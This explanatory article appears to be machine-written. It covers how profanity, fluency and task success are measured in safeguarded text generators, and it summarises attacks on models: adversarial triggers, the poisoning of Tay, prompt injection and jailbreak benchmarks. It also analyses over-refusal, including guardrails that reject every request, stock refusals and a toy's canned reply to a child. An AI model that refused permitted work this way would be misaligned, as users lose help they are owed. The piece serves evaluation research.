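# Measuring profanity together with fluency and task success in safeguarded text generators

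## What is a safeguarded text generator?

A text generator is a program that writes sentences, for example to translate, answer questions, hold a conversation or rewrite a review in another tone. Nearly all text generators today are language models, which learn to write from very large collections of human text. Those collections contain swearing, insults and more harmful language, all of which the model can reproduce. A safeguarded text generator is a language model that its developers have trained, steered or filtered to avoid producing profane or otherwise unwanted text, even when a user tries to provoke it. Any measure with this purpose counts as a safeguard, whether it acts during training, while the model writes or after it has finished.

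A safeguarded text generator has to keep out unwanted text and still write fluently. In *Profanity-Avoiding Training Framework for Seq2seq Models with Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) aim for a model that "generates fluent sentences with a minimal ratio of profanity". Fluency and profanity need separate measurements, and both depend on how a language model puts a sentence together.

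### How a language model writes

A language model predicts the next word using only the words before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for". The example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with smaller values for other words. To write, the program picks one of these words, adds it to the phrase and computes new probabilities. If it adds "all", the word "the" then has a probability of 0.77. The program repeats these steps until the text is complete.

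Strictly speaking, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, tokens mostly match whole words, but a 12-word German title by Einstein splits into 27 tokens. A ban on a swear word therefore has to cover the pieces that can spell it as well as the word itself.

Decoding is the procedure that turns probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same input gives different texts on different runs, and an improbable swear word will eventually appear. *A Framework for Real-time Safeguarding the Text Generation of Large Language Model* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes beam search, which keeps several partial sentences, scores each by the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities, and drops those with lower scores. The same model can therefore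 appear more or less profane depending on the decoding procedure.

Zhang and colleagues used an encoder-decoder model, also called a sequence-to-sequence model. The encoder reads the whole input and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The decoder then writes the output one token at a time, using those vectors and the tokens it has already produced. This design suits tasks that map one text onto another, such as translation, where input and output often differ in length. It has also been used for conversation. The BlenderBot system that Facebook's researchers used in 2020 was a sequence-to-sequence model with 2.7 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers).

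Current chat models such as GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral are decoders with no separate encoder, and they treat the whole exchange as one running text, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. A system prompt with the operator's standing instructions comes first, the user's message follows, and the model continues from there. Instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with suitable responses, makes the model continue with an answer.

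The change of design matters for safeguards because a chat model's user can type any instruction, including one to swear, while a sentiment-changing model is only given a sentence to rewrite. A chat model can also decline in words, which a translator trained only on sentence pairs has no examples of.

### How profanity reaches the output

Zhang and colleagues attribute profanity both to patterns the model learned from its training text and to inputs that trigger it during use.

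*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) examined training text as a source of toxic output. It scored the documents used to train GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, with Perspective API, a widely used classifier that rates a text's toxicity between 0 and 1. About 4.3% of the documents, or roughly 340,000 of some 8 million, scored 0.5 or more, even though OpenAI had already excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities. In an open replica of the collection, the figure was 2.1%. When GPT-2 generated 100 texts without a prompt, the expected score of the most toxic one was 0.65.

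To test how much the input contributes to toxic output, the same researchers cut 100,000 web sentences in half and had several models continue each first half 25 times. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic openings and 48% of the harmless ones. Some of the harmless openings that led every model to produce toxic text merely began a quotation or broke off after words like "full of".

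One comparison in the study helps separate the two causes. CTRL is a model that writes in the style of a chosen source. When it was set to Wikipedia and given no prompt, it was markedly less toxic than the other models. Given harmless openings, it still produced something toxic for 44% of them, so the Wikipedia style did little to prevent toxic text when the model was continuing a sentence someone else had started.

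An attacker can deliberately make a model produce unwanted text. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier work in which small changes to an input made a sequence-to-sequence model emit chosen words, and they warn that human readers can miss such triggers. If a little profanity remains in the training data, the model may never produce it in normal use, but an attacker may still be able to elicit it. Evaluators therefore distinguish clean input, which is ordinary text, from attacked input, which someone has altered or chosen to make the model produce unwanted text.

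The best-known case is Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft launched on 23 March 2016 to talk with strangers on Twitter. Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016) that Tay was meant to learn more the more people chatted with it. Within a day it was posting racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft suspended the account. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised that Friday and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people".

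Lee did not explain how the attack worked. According to PCWorld, many people believed that users had asked Tay to repeat phrases and that Tay then added those phrases to its vocabulary. If so, one user's hostile input also became training text for the replies to everyone else. Lee also wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had overlooked this specific attack, so Tay was a safeguarded generator whose safeguards failed.

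### Where a safeguard can sit

Developers can intervene as early as the training data. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a paper on making language models less toxic, compares two ways of cleaning it. A word filter removes every training example that contains a word from a reference list. A toxicity filter removes examples that a classifier scores above a threshold of 0.25, so it catches abuse that uses no listed word. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, the Facebook study that used BlenderBot, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) also tried removing all posts by authors who had more than 12% of their posts flagged by a classifier. They noted that all such cleaning has a weakness, because a model trained on no offensive language has no examples of how to answer it. Their models often copied the user's words, so they could copy insults too.

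Developers can also change the training objective, the quantity that training minimises, instead of the data. This objective usually measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty for sentences that are close in meaning to a short list of profane examples. Direct preference optimization, one of the methods that *IF-GUIDE* uses for comparison, trains on pairs of completions for the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred completion relative to the other. It also penalises drifting far from the original model, because a model trained too strongly to avoid toxic text may lose other abilities.

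Steering works during generation and leaves the trained model as it is. In its crudest form, which Gehman and colleagues tested, the program sets the probability of every word on a list of profanity and slurs to zero. Finer versions bring in a second model. For each candidate token $x$ that could follow the text so far $c$, the second model estimates the probability that the text will satisfy a constraint $a$, such as "not toxic". A common way to combine the two, Dong and colleagues note, is multiplication:

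$$p(x \mid c, a) \propto p(x \mid c)\; p(a \mid x)$$

Suppose the language model assigns a probability of 0.40 to a swear word and 0.30 to a mild word. The second model estimates the chance of non-toxic text as 0.05 after the swear word and 0.95 after the mild one. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.020 for the swear word and 0.285 for the mild one, which makes the mild word about fourteen times as likely as the swear word.

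Intervening at every token is slow. Dong and colleagues report that GeDi, one such method, took 0.98 seconds to write 50 tokens, while plain GPT-2 took 0.12. Their own system, LLMSafeGuard, intervenes only at selected steps of beam search. It compares the leading candidates with a stock of toxic examples, rejects those that are too similar, and goes back to an earlier step if none is left. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, adjust the vectors that represent the prompt instead of changing how tokens are chosen. Their method shifts these vectors a few times in the direction that lowers the toxicity of the continuation, and stops as soon as the toxicity score drops below 0.5.

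A filter on the finished text needs no access to the model's workings. In one set-up that Xu and colleagues tested, a classifier reads the chatbot's reply and, if it finds the reply unsafe, substitutes a stock sentence that begins "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say." Another version changes the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics. The same classifier can screen the user's message before the model answers. A program can also rewrite an offensive sentence instead of discarding it. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work on translating such sentences into innocuous ones. Developers can improve a filter without retraining the generator, but anyone who downloads an openly released model can delete the filter, and too many false alarms spoil the conversation.

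Training the model to refuse builds the same behaviour into the generator. Xu and colleagues ran their classifier over the training conversations, and wherever the last message or the reply to it was unsafe, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. In one example, the user writes "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the original reply expresses hatred in return. The new reply suggests talking about Party City. After training on such pairs, the model changes the subject without needing a classifier. Refusal training in current chat models uses the same principle, but the replies openly decline instead of abruptly changing the subject.

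A safeguard's effect depends a good deal on where it is placed. In Gehman and colleagues' test on harmless openings, the word ban lowered GPT-2's rate only from 48% to 43%, while further training on non-toxic web text lowered it to 23%. PPLM, which steers the model by using a classifier's feedback to alter its internal state, reached 17%. That figure is somewhat low for a fair comparison, because the researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM and 25 for the others, which gave it fewer chances to fail. PPLM also took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 for plain GPT-2.

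### Profanity, toxicity and harmful content

The word ban's poor results point to a distinction researchers have not always made. Xu and colleagues, citing an earlier survey, say that practitioners often use "hate speech", "abusive messages", "cyberbullying" and "profanity" interchangeably, though the terms may refer to different things.

A text is profane if it contains a swear word or a similar expression. Toxicity depends on the text's effect on other people. Perspective API defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Friends can swear at each other without being toxic, while even a polite sentence can be vicious. When a user asked Tay whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up, a reply that no list of swear words would have caught. Harmful content is a broader category that includes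 text that does damage whatever its tone, such as wrong medical advice or instructions for a weapon.

Research moved in this direction partly because swear words turned out to be a poor guide to abuse. Xu and colleagues paid people to goad chatbots into offensive replies, then sorted the offensive language in their messages. Most of it was hate speech against groups, personal attacks, and less explicit offence with no profanity in it. The word ban on GPT-2 also supports this point. It barely changed the toxicity scores, although it should have improved them a great deal, since toxicity classifiers are known to rely on swear words.

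The other reason is that models became more useful. A program that only turns praise into complaint can embarrass its owner, but one that answers technical questions can also help someone do harm, even in polite language. Toxicity remains a concern, and Saglam and Kalogerias were still working on it in 2026 because models that have only been through pretraining (the initial training on raw text) continue to produce it from harmless prompts.

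A safeguard that works for one kind of content may not work for another. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering text related to biological threats out of pretraining data produced models without the dangerous knowledge, and that this protection held up against later tampering. Filtering has not protected as durably against toxicity. One hypothesis, which the study takes from earlier work, is that a model sometimes has to "understand" harmful behaviour to resist it. Xu and colleagues had a similar concern about chatbots that had never encountered an insult. Another likely reason is that a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words, whereas a laboratory procedure depends on specific facts that may be absent from the training text.

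### Two families of metric

Zhang and colleagues divide the measurements for a safeguarded generator into adversarial and linguistic metrics. Adversarial metrics measure how much unwanted text the generator produces, especially when someone is trying to elicit it. They include the profanity rate, the share of outputs with at least one profane expression, and the attack success rate, the share of attack goals for which a judge finds the unwanted text in the output. The judge may be a word list, a classifier, another language model or a person. Linguistic metrics measure the quality of the text. Fluency is how natural and grammatical the text is, and task success is how well it does what the user asked. Xu and colleagues similarly assessed chatbots on two axes, offensiveness and engagingness, and doubted that making a chatbot less offensive had to make it less engaging.

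## Why is a low profanity rate not enough?

A profanity rate doesn't measure whether a generator's output is useful. Zhang and colleagues add linguistic metrics because the model's ultimate goal is to write fluent sentences and accomplish its task. Switching the generator off would also remove profanity, so a safeguard has failed if it removes profanity by ruining the generator's sentences or preventing it from completing its task.

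### Three useless safeguards with perfect scores

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model must turn positive restaurant reviews into negative ones. Any one of three crude safeguards could reduce such a model's profanity rate to zero.

The simplest way for a generator to achieve a low profanity rate is to return nothing. An empty text contains no swear words, so it counts as clean even though the task fails. A fluency score may not reveal the problem, because there is no text to score, and if the evaluation program skips blanks when it computes the average, they don't affect the result.

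A generator can also achieve a low profanity rate by answering every input with the same polite refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." This sentence is grammatical and natural. It may even score higher for fluency than a real attempt at the task, because automatic fluency measures often reward predictable text, and a stock apology is very predictable. Detecting this failure requires a measure of task success.

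The last is to delete every listed word from the finished text. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues doubled the length of a profanity list by adding the words that the reviews use most similarly to each entry, then removed all of them from the model's output. One attacked review came out as "food is , not worth at all" and another as "and the chicken was like". Both are obviously broken. Task success is less clear-cut, because the first still conveys a bad opinion but the second no longer conveys any opinion.

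| Safeguard | Profanity rate | Fluency | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty output | Passes | No text to score | Fails |
| Fixed polite refusal | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Deletion of listed words | Passes if the judge uses the same list | Fails | Varies |

The condition on deletion matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues also had human annotators check for profanity, and the annotators still found it in more than 40% of the outputs after the deletions.

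A profanity count is also needed because text can be fluent and complete its task while still containing profanity. When Zhang and colleagues attacked their model without any safeguard, it turned "food is always amazing no matter what i order" into "food is sh**, not worth at all" (asterisks in the original). The output is readable, stays on the subject and reverses the opinion, as the task requires. With their safeguard in place, the model wrote "food is always a complete waste of money", which meets the same requirements without the swear word.

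### The four cells of an evaluation

A full evaluation measures a system's safety and quality on both clean and attacked input, which gives four results. Quality here means fluency and task success together.

| | Safety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean input** | How often does ordinary use produce profanity? | How well does the system write and do its task in ordinary use? |
| **Attacked input** | How often can an attacker obtain profanity? | How well does the system write and do its task during an attack? |

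Safety on clean input affects people who have done nothing to provoke the model. It also provides a baseline. If a model swears in 5% of its ordinary replies and 8% of its replies under attack, most of the profanity would occur without the attack. Papers on defences usually lead with safety on attacked input, but this figure means little without a description of the attack, since a weak attack makes any safeguard look strong. Quality on clean input shows how much the safeguard worsens replies for ordinary users, provided that the evaluators also test the same model without it.

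Quality on attacked input, also known as utility under attack, shows whether a system keeps working while someone interferes with it. The clearest examples come from research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document or web page that a model reads for a user. The user is not the attacker and still wants the task done, so *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the share of user tasks solved without an attack, the share solved during one, and the attack success rate. It does not report safety on clean input. Clean input contains no injected instruction to follow, so this is a smaller omission than it would be for profanity, which a model can produce without an attack.

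Defences with similar attack success rates can differ widely in utility under attack, the share of tasks the model still completes. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) show this in *PIArena*, a platform for testing such defences. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that carry out tasks with software tools, PromptArmor and DataFilter held the attack success rate to 6% and 8%, but the model completed 38% of its tasks under attack with PromptArmor and 68% with DataFilter.

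Text quality under attack is useful to measure, but it is the measurement evaluators most often omit. One reason is that they assume attacks don't affect quality. Zhang and colleagues measured quality only on clean input because they held that their attacks leave it unchanged. One of their examples casts some doubt on this. Given a complaint about cold, greasy pizza, the attacked but safeguarded model wrote "and the chicken was bland", which is fluent and free of profanity but about the wrong food. The model without a safeguard also wrote about chicken, so the safeguard probably didn't cause the mistake. Only a comparison of quality with and without the attack could show whether the attack caused it or the model makes such mistakes anyway.

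Sometimes an evaluation's definitions keep it from detecting unusable output. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue that a defence should be tested for both effectiveness and utility, and they show that several published defences do worse than their developers claimed. But they measure utility on clean data and effectiveness on attacked data, where they compare the output only with what the attacker wanted. If an attacked model writes gibberish, it has not done the attacker's task, so the defence gets full marks for effectiveness.

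Geng and colleagues enter "N/A" for the utility under attack of detectors that block suspicious input, because a flagged input produces no proper response and they consider measuring utility meaningless in that case. But the user's task is still unfinished, and it would count as a failure under the definition of utility in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, which is the share of user tasks solved. Entering "N/A" therefore omits a low score that would have to be reported for other defences.

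Some attacks leave little task success to measure. If a user's whole message is a demand that a chatbot swear, no legitimate task remains once the chatbot declines. An evaluator can still check whether the refusal is well written and offers the user anything, but a low completion rate would not be a fault. In Zhang and colleagues' case, the model still has a legitimate task, because it has to rewrite the restaurant review even when the review contains an attack.

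### Refusal that passes for safety

Real systems come close to giving every prompt the same refusal. Most of the evidence concerns harmful requests or prompt injection rather than profanity, but the same problem arises with any safeguard that can lower its failure rate by answering fewer requests.

In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (February 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues gave 520 harmful instructions to several chat models and had another language model judge the replies. With no attack and no added defence, nearly all the safe replies from two of the models were refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat replied safely to 99.8% of the instructions and refused 99.4%, while Qwen-7B-Chat replied safely to 100% and refused 99.4%.

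Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of possible over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. Their results can't establish that, because every instruction in the set was harmful and refusing was the right response. A model that declines only harmful requests and a model that declines everything would both score close to 100% in both columns, so distinguishing them requires benign prompts. The study did include XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting over-refusal, but combined it with jailbreak attacks, which are texts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 83.4% of the time in that test, but some of those refusals may have been reactions to the attack rather than to the question inside it.

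Another row in the same results shows why refusal and safety should be measured separately. Pangu-Embedded-7B-Think, a version of a Huawei model that reasons before it answers, refused 86.2% of the harmful instructions but gave safe replies to only 75.0%, so at least 11% of its replies were counted as both refusals and unsafe. This can happen when a model apologises and then supplies the harmful content, or when the judge makes mistakes.

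A clearer case of useless safety appears in Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, a July study of guardrails, which are separate programs that decide whether a model may answer. The study covers models that take images as well as text. One of the guardrails tested for comparison, QGuard, let no unsafe response through, and it also rejected every safe request. Its $F_1$ score, a common summary of a classifier's accuracy, was still about 0.67. The formula combines precision, the share of rejected requests that were really unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe requests that the guardrail rejected. If half of the test requests are unsafe, rejecting everything gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1:

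$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

The score rises with the share of unsafe requests in the test, even when the guardrail is no better at telling them from safe ones. In one of Li and Zhan's jailbreak tests, the same policy of rejecting every request scored 0.78. On their main test with the LLaVA model, QGuard also scored higher than the ProGuard guardrail, which scored 0.45 but let about a third of the safe requests through.

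These results may be unfair to QGuard's developers, because Li and Zhan ran QGuard themselves while promoting their own guardrail. They also report that QGuard ranked unsafe requests above safe ones no better than chance, with a value of exactly 0.5. A program that gives every request the same score would produce that value, so the set-up may be at fault rather than the method. Either way, a report that gave only the share of unsafe responses would have ranked QGuard first.

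Other safeguards have caused less complete failures. In Geng and colleagues' tests, the detector Attention Tracker cut attack success to 1% or less on average, but the model's average utility on clean input fell from 74% to 15%. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites an AgentDojo result in which a detector's false alarms reduced GPT-4o's utility from 69.0% to 41.5% when there was no attack. In *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak defence, adding the guardrail Llama Guard lowered the average score on 1,120 short Quora questions from 8.62 to 1.10. Here too, a competitor implemented the safeguard. The automatic judge that gave the scores agreed only loosely with human annotators, but noise in its scoring is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

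Such losses can go unnoticed because nobody has to report them. According to *AlcaTRAz*, the original Llama Guard paper gives no utility figure for benign queries. *The Price of Safety* makes a similar complaint about research on defences against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in a model's stored notes. It says that most papers report the attack success rate and only a few add a single utility figure.

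Counting refusals on harmless requests would catch many of these cases, but not all. *SoK* (2025), a survey that tested many defences under the same conditions, found that one called back translation made models answer badly without making them refuse much more often. Refusals rose by only 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points, while accuracy on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions, fell by 39 to 60 points.

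### When safety comes first

One reasonable objection is that safety should come first in some products. The maker of a talking toy, for example, may decide that no gain in fluency could make up for even one obscene reply to a four-year-old.

That is a good argument against accepting more profanity in exchange for quality, but quality still matters, because on safety alone a toy that never spoke would rank best. The maker therefore treats safety as a constraint, setting a maximum profanity rate on clean and attacked input and discarding every system that exceeds it. If several systems remain, the maker chooses among them by quality.

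*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful reply its safety policy allows. A clearly unsafe reply earns no reward however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one earns little. In the evaluation, a judge first labels each reply safe or unsafe. The researchers then average the helpfulness ratings, from 1 to 4, of the safe replies only, so an unsafe reply cannot raise the average. This average should be reported with the safety rate, because a model with ten excellent safe replies and ninety unsafe ones would still score high on helpfulness.

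An evaluation can put safety first and still penalize unhelpful refusals. *HiRoute* (2026) rates helpfulness only for replies already judged safe. A bare refusal gets 1 or 2 points out of 10, while specific guidance within safe limits can get 9 or 10. *DailySafe* (2026) fails an assistant that only gives a warning, with nothing the user can act on. An assistant that stops a dangerous plan can pass if it also asks a necessary question or offers a safe alternative.

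Children's products show why a low profanity rate is not enough. For a study that Dezeen (2026) covered in March, researchers filmed 14 children in London playing with Gabbo, a soft toy that holds conversations using generative AI. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a five-year-old telling the toy "I love you". Gabbo replied, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." The reply reads like a stock safety message, and it would pass a profanity check and a fluency test. The researchers worried that responses like this could leave a child without comfort. For a toy sold as a friend, that is a failure of the task and arguably of safety.

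## How is the rate of profanity counted?

To compute a profanity rate, an evaluator collects a generator's outputs, has a judge check each one, and divides the number judged profane by the total:

$$\text{profanity rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(y_i)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the outputs, and $J(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge finds at least one profane expression in $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues call this rate the ratio of sentences with profanity (ROP), because each of their outputs is one sentence. An output with one mild oath counts as much as an output with a string of obscenities. The formula doesn't specify what counts as one output or who judges it, and either choice can change the result severalfold.

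### Tokens, sentences and conversations

Suppose a chatbot holds 100 conversations, each with 10 sentences of 15 tokens. It produces 20 swear words of one token each, never two in the same sentence. The profanity rate then depends on the unit and on how the swear words are spread:

| Unit | Swear words in 20 conversations | Swear words in 2 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 20 of 15,000 (0.13%) | 20 of 15,000 (0.13%) |
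| Sentence | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| Conversation | 20 of 100 (20%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |

In the middle column, the rate per conversation is 150 times the rate per token, although both describe the same text. The token rate also falls if the chatbot writes more harmless words around each swear word. The conversation rate is closer to what users experience, but it rises with the length of the conversation. If each sentence independently has a probability $p$ of being profane, a conversation of $n$ sentences contains profanity with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.02$, that is 18% after 10 sentences and 64% after 50. Two chatbots' conversation rates are therefore comparable only if their conversations are about equally long.

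Even low rates matter in a heavily used product. *GLaM* (2021), Google's paper on one of its language models, warns that one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for many applications. Small tests can't reliably detect rates this low. Zhang and colleagues tested on 100 sentences, but a model that uses profanity in 3% of its sentences on average would still produce 100 clean sentences about 5% of the time.

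### Word lists

The simplest way to count profanity is to have a program search each output for terms on a profanity list. Anyone with the list can repeat the count and get the same result.

A program that looks for listed strings of letters anywhere in the text also flags harmless words that contain them. In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. Matching only whole words solves this problem but misses plurals, compounds and altered spellings that aren't on the list. Language models produced altered spellings in the tests by Gehman and colleagues, where GPT-3 wrote an obscene insult with dollar signs in place of the letter s, and CTRL wrote others with dashes in place of letters.

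A word list matches words regardless of how a speaker uses them. It flags a news report that quotes an insult, or members of a group who use a former slur for themselves. It also misses abuse in ordinary words, such as Tay's denial of the Holocaust. In *CausalDetox*, a paper on making language models less toxic, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise say that word filters miss toxicity that depends on context.

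No list is complete, even for swear words, so Zhang and colleagues also had people check their outputs. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, did better than a rule-based search for offensive terms.

Counting profanity with a word list is least informative when the safeguard uses the same list. *Towards A Friendly Online Community* (Tran, Zhang and Soleymani, 2020) describes a system that rewrites offensive Reddit comments without any of 1,580 restricted words. Its success was measured as the share of outputs containing none of those words. Simply deleting the words scored 100%, but raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, from 458 to 1,260. The paper's own system discards any candidate sentence containing a listed word, so its near-perfect score follows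 largely from its design. Three people also rated 100 outputs from each of four systems, but only for content and grammar, so offensiveness was still measured with the list.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier trained on texts that people have labelled gives each new text a score. The evaluator chooses a threshold and counts every text that scores above it as unwanted. Perspective API, which Gehman and colleagues used, was in 2020 a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. It scores toxicity and several other attributes, including profanity, which covers swear words, curses and other obscene language. The profanity score is the closest match to a profanity rate, but most researchers have used only the toxicity score, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Toxicity is only partly related to profanity.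 Across Gehman and colleagues' prompts, the toxicity score had a correlation of 0.43 with the presence of words from a profanity list.

The threshold is often arbitrary. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5, while other researchers have used values such as 0.7 and often have not reported them. Gehman and colleagues treat the score as the probability that a text is toxic, because its developers had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half harmless.

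This matters because toxic text is usually rare. Suppose that 90% of the texts scoring 0.9 in an evenly mixed collection are toxic. If only 2% of the texts in another collection are toxic, but they otherwise resemble those in the even mix, the probability that a text scoring 0.9 is toxic is:

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 0.16$$

Most texts with that score would therefore be false alarms.

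Classifiers raise false alarms because they rely on vocabulary. In an early evaluation by Jigsaw's researchers, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. Gehman and colleagues found that toxicity scores rose with the likelihood that a text was in African American English, with correlations of 0.16 for prompts and 0.21 for the human-written continuations. These correlations don't prove that the scores were wrong, since the texts may also have differed in subject. However, Hartmann and colleagues cite other studies in which classifiers over-flagged this dialect, and report the same problem for reclaimed slurs and replies that argue against hate speech.

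Classifiers also miss a lot of offensive text. Perspective gave an insult that GPT-3 wrote with dollar signs a score of 0.62, but gave the same insult 0.92 when GPT-3 spelled it out in another continuation of the same prompt. An insult that CTRL wrote with dashes scored only 0.08. Classifiers often miss implicit hate because recognising it takes background knowledge. Performance also varies by language. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Perspective also processes only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its published documentation omits, so a swear word near the end of a long chatbot reply has no effect on the score.

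Three members of Gehman's team judged 100 web documents and 100 texts by GPT-2 to check how well Perspective agreed with people. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the human-written texts and 80% of the machine-written ones. With so few texts, the difference could be due to chance, but Perspective's correlation with their judgments was also lower for the machine-written texts (0.65, compared with 0.83). Perspective was probably less accurate on machine-written text, which is what their study used it to judge.

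### Human annotators

People can tell a quotation from an insult if they see enough of the conversation. They can also recognise a new spelling or a veiled threat. But they miss slang they don't know, and a reader from outside a group may mistake its friendly use of a slur for abuse. Gehman and colleagues note that annotators often disagree about hate speech, partly because their identities affect what they perceive as hateful.

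The instructions given to annotators also affect the labels. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met either condition. Jigsaw therefore trained Perspective on labels that don't match the definition its users read.

Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. If two annotators each flag 5% of texts completely at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them, because both leave most texts unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

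$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two random annotators get a kappa of 0, while perfect agreement gives 1. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour by AI systems, had pairs of people decide whether each of 90 model responses broke a written rule. They agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. Even with a written rule, human labels are not a perfectly consistent standard for checking an automatic judge.

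Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that human annotation is slow and expensive, and that reading abuse for hours can harm the annotators. Evaluators often have people label a sample, then use those labels to check an automatic judge that processes the rest.

### Language models with a written policy

An evaluator can use a language model as a judge by giving it a text and a policy describing what to flag. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of moderation on the streaming site Twitch, used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether texts contained swear words. The prompt instructed the model to "act like a human judge" and answer true or false. It didn't define a swear word or mention quotations and disguised spellings, so how the model handled them depended on what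 it had learned in training. A more detailed policy could cover these cases, and the evaluator can change it without training a new classifier.

A capable model with a clear rule can be nearly as consistent as human annotators. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the language-model judge agreed with the annotators at a kappa of 0.71, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.76. That study wasn't about profanity, and results in other studies vary widely.

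*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared a language model's verdicts with human labels for hate speech. The model found 91.8% of the hateful texts, but only 81.7% of the texts it flagged were hateful according to the human labels. It labelled 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. These figures and the model's overall accuracy of 86.6% imply that it flagged about 18% of the harmless texts.

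A false-alarm rate like that would ruin a count of something rare. If $\pi$ is the true share of profane outputs, $r$ the share of them that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of clean outputs that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is:

$$\text{measured rate} = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

With $r = 0.918$, $f = 0.18$ and a true rate of 2%, the measured rate is about 19%. A safeguard that removed all the profanity would lower it only to 18%, and so would appear nearly useless. Swearing is easier to recognise than hate speech, so a profanity judge should make fewer false alarms, but evaluators still need to know $f$ before they interpret a low rate. The same errors distort attack success rates.

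False alarms can also occur without swear words. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, GPT-4o rated comments that people considered benign. It wrongly flagged a larger share of the comments with offensive terms than of those without, but roughly half of its false alarms were comments with no offensive terms.

In other settings, language models miss far more than they over-flag. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) had several models label Bengali social media posts, and the models missed an average of 79.9% of the posts that people had labelled hateful. That group had only 46 posts, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the models clearly erred in the opposite direction from the judge in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*. Language models also don't always outperform older software. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) compared automatic judgments of sensitive sentences with experts'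 labels, and a traditional classifier achieved the best overall $F_1$ score, at only 0.53.

For these reasons, *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) recommends rechecking a judge against human ratings for each model, prompting strategy and setting. It also notes that earlier studies mostly report correlations. A correlation can hide a consistent bias. If a judge rates every text one point higher than people do, its scores correlate perfectly with theirs even though they never match.

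### Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability

All the measures so far treat each output separately, but a model that samples its words can give many different continuations of the same prompt. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues introduced two measures for this case with RealToxicityPrompts, their collection of halved web sentences. For $M$ prompts with $k$ continuations each, let $s_{ij}$ be the toxicity score of continuation $j$ for prompt $i$:

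$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max_{j} s_{ij}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{\text{number of prompts with } \max_j s_{ij} \ge 0.5}{M}$$

The expected maximum measures how toxic the worst continuation tends to be. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts that yield at least one toxic continuation.

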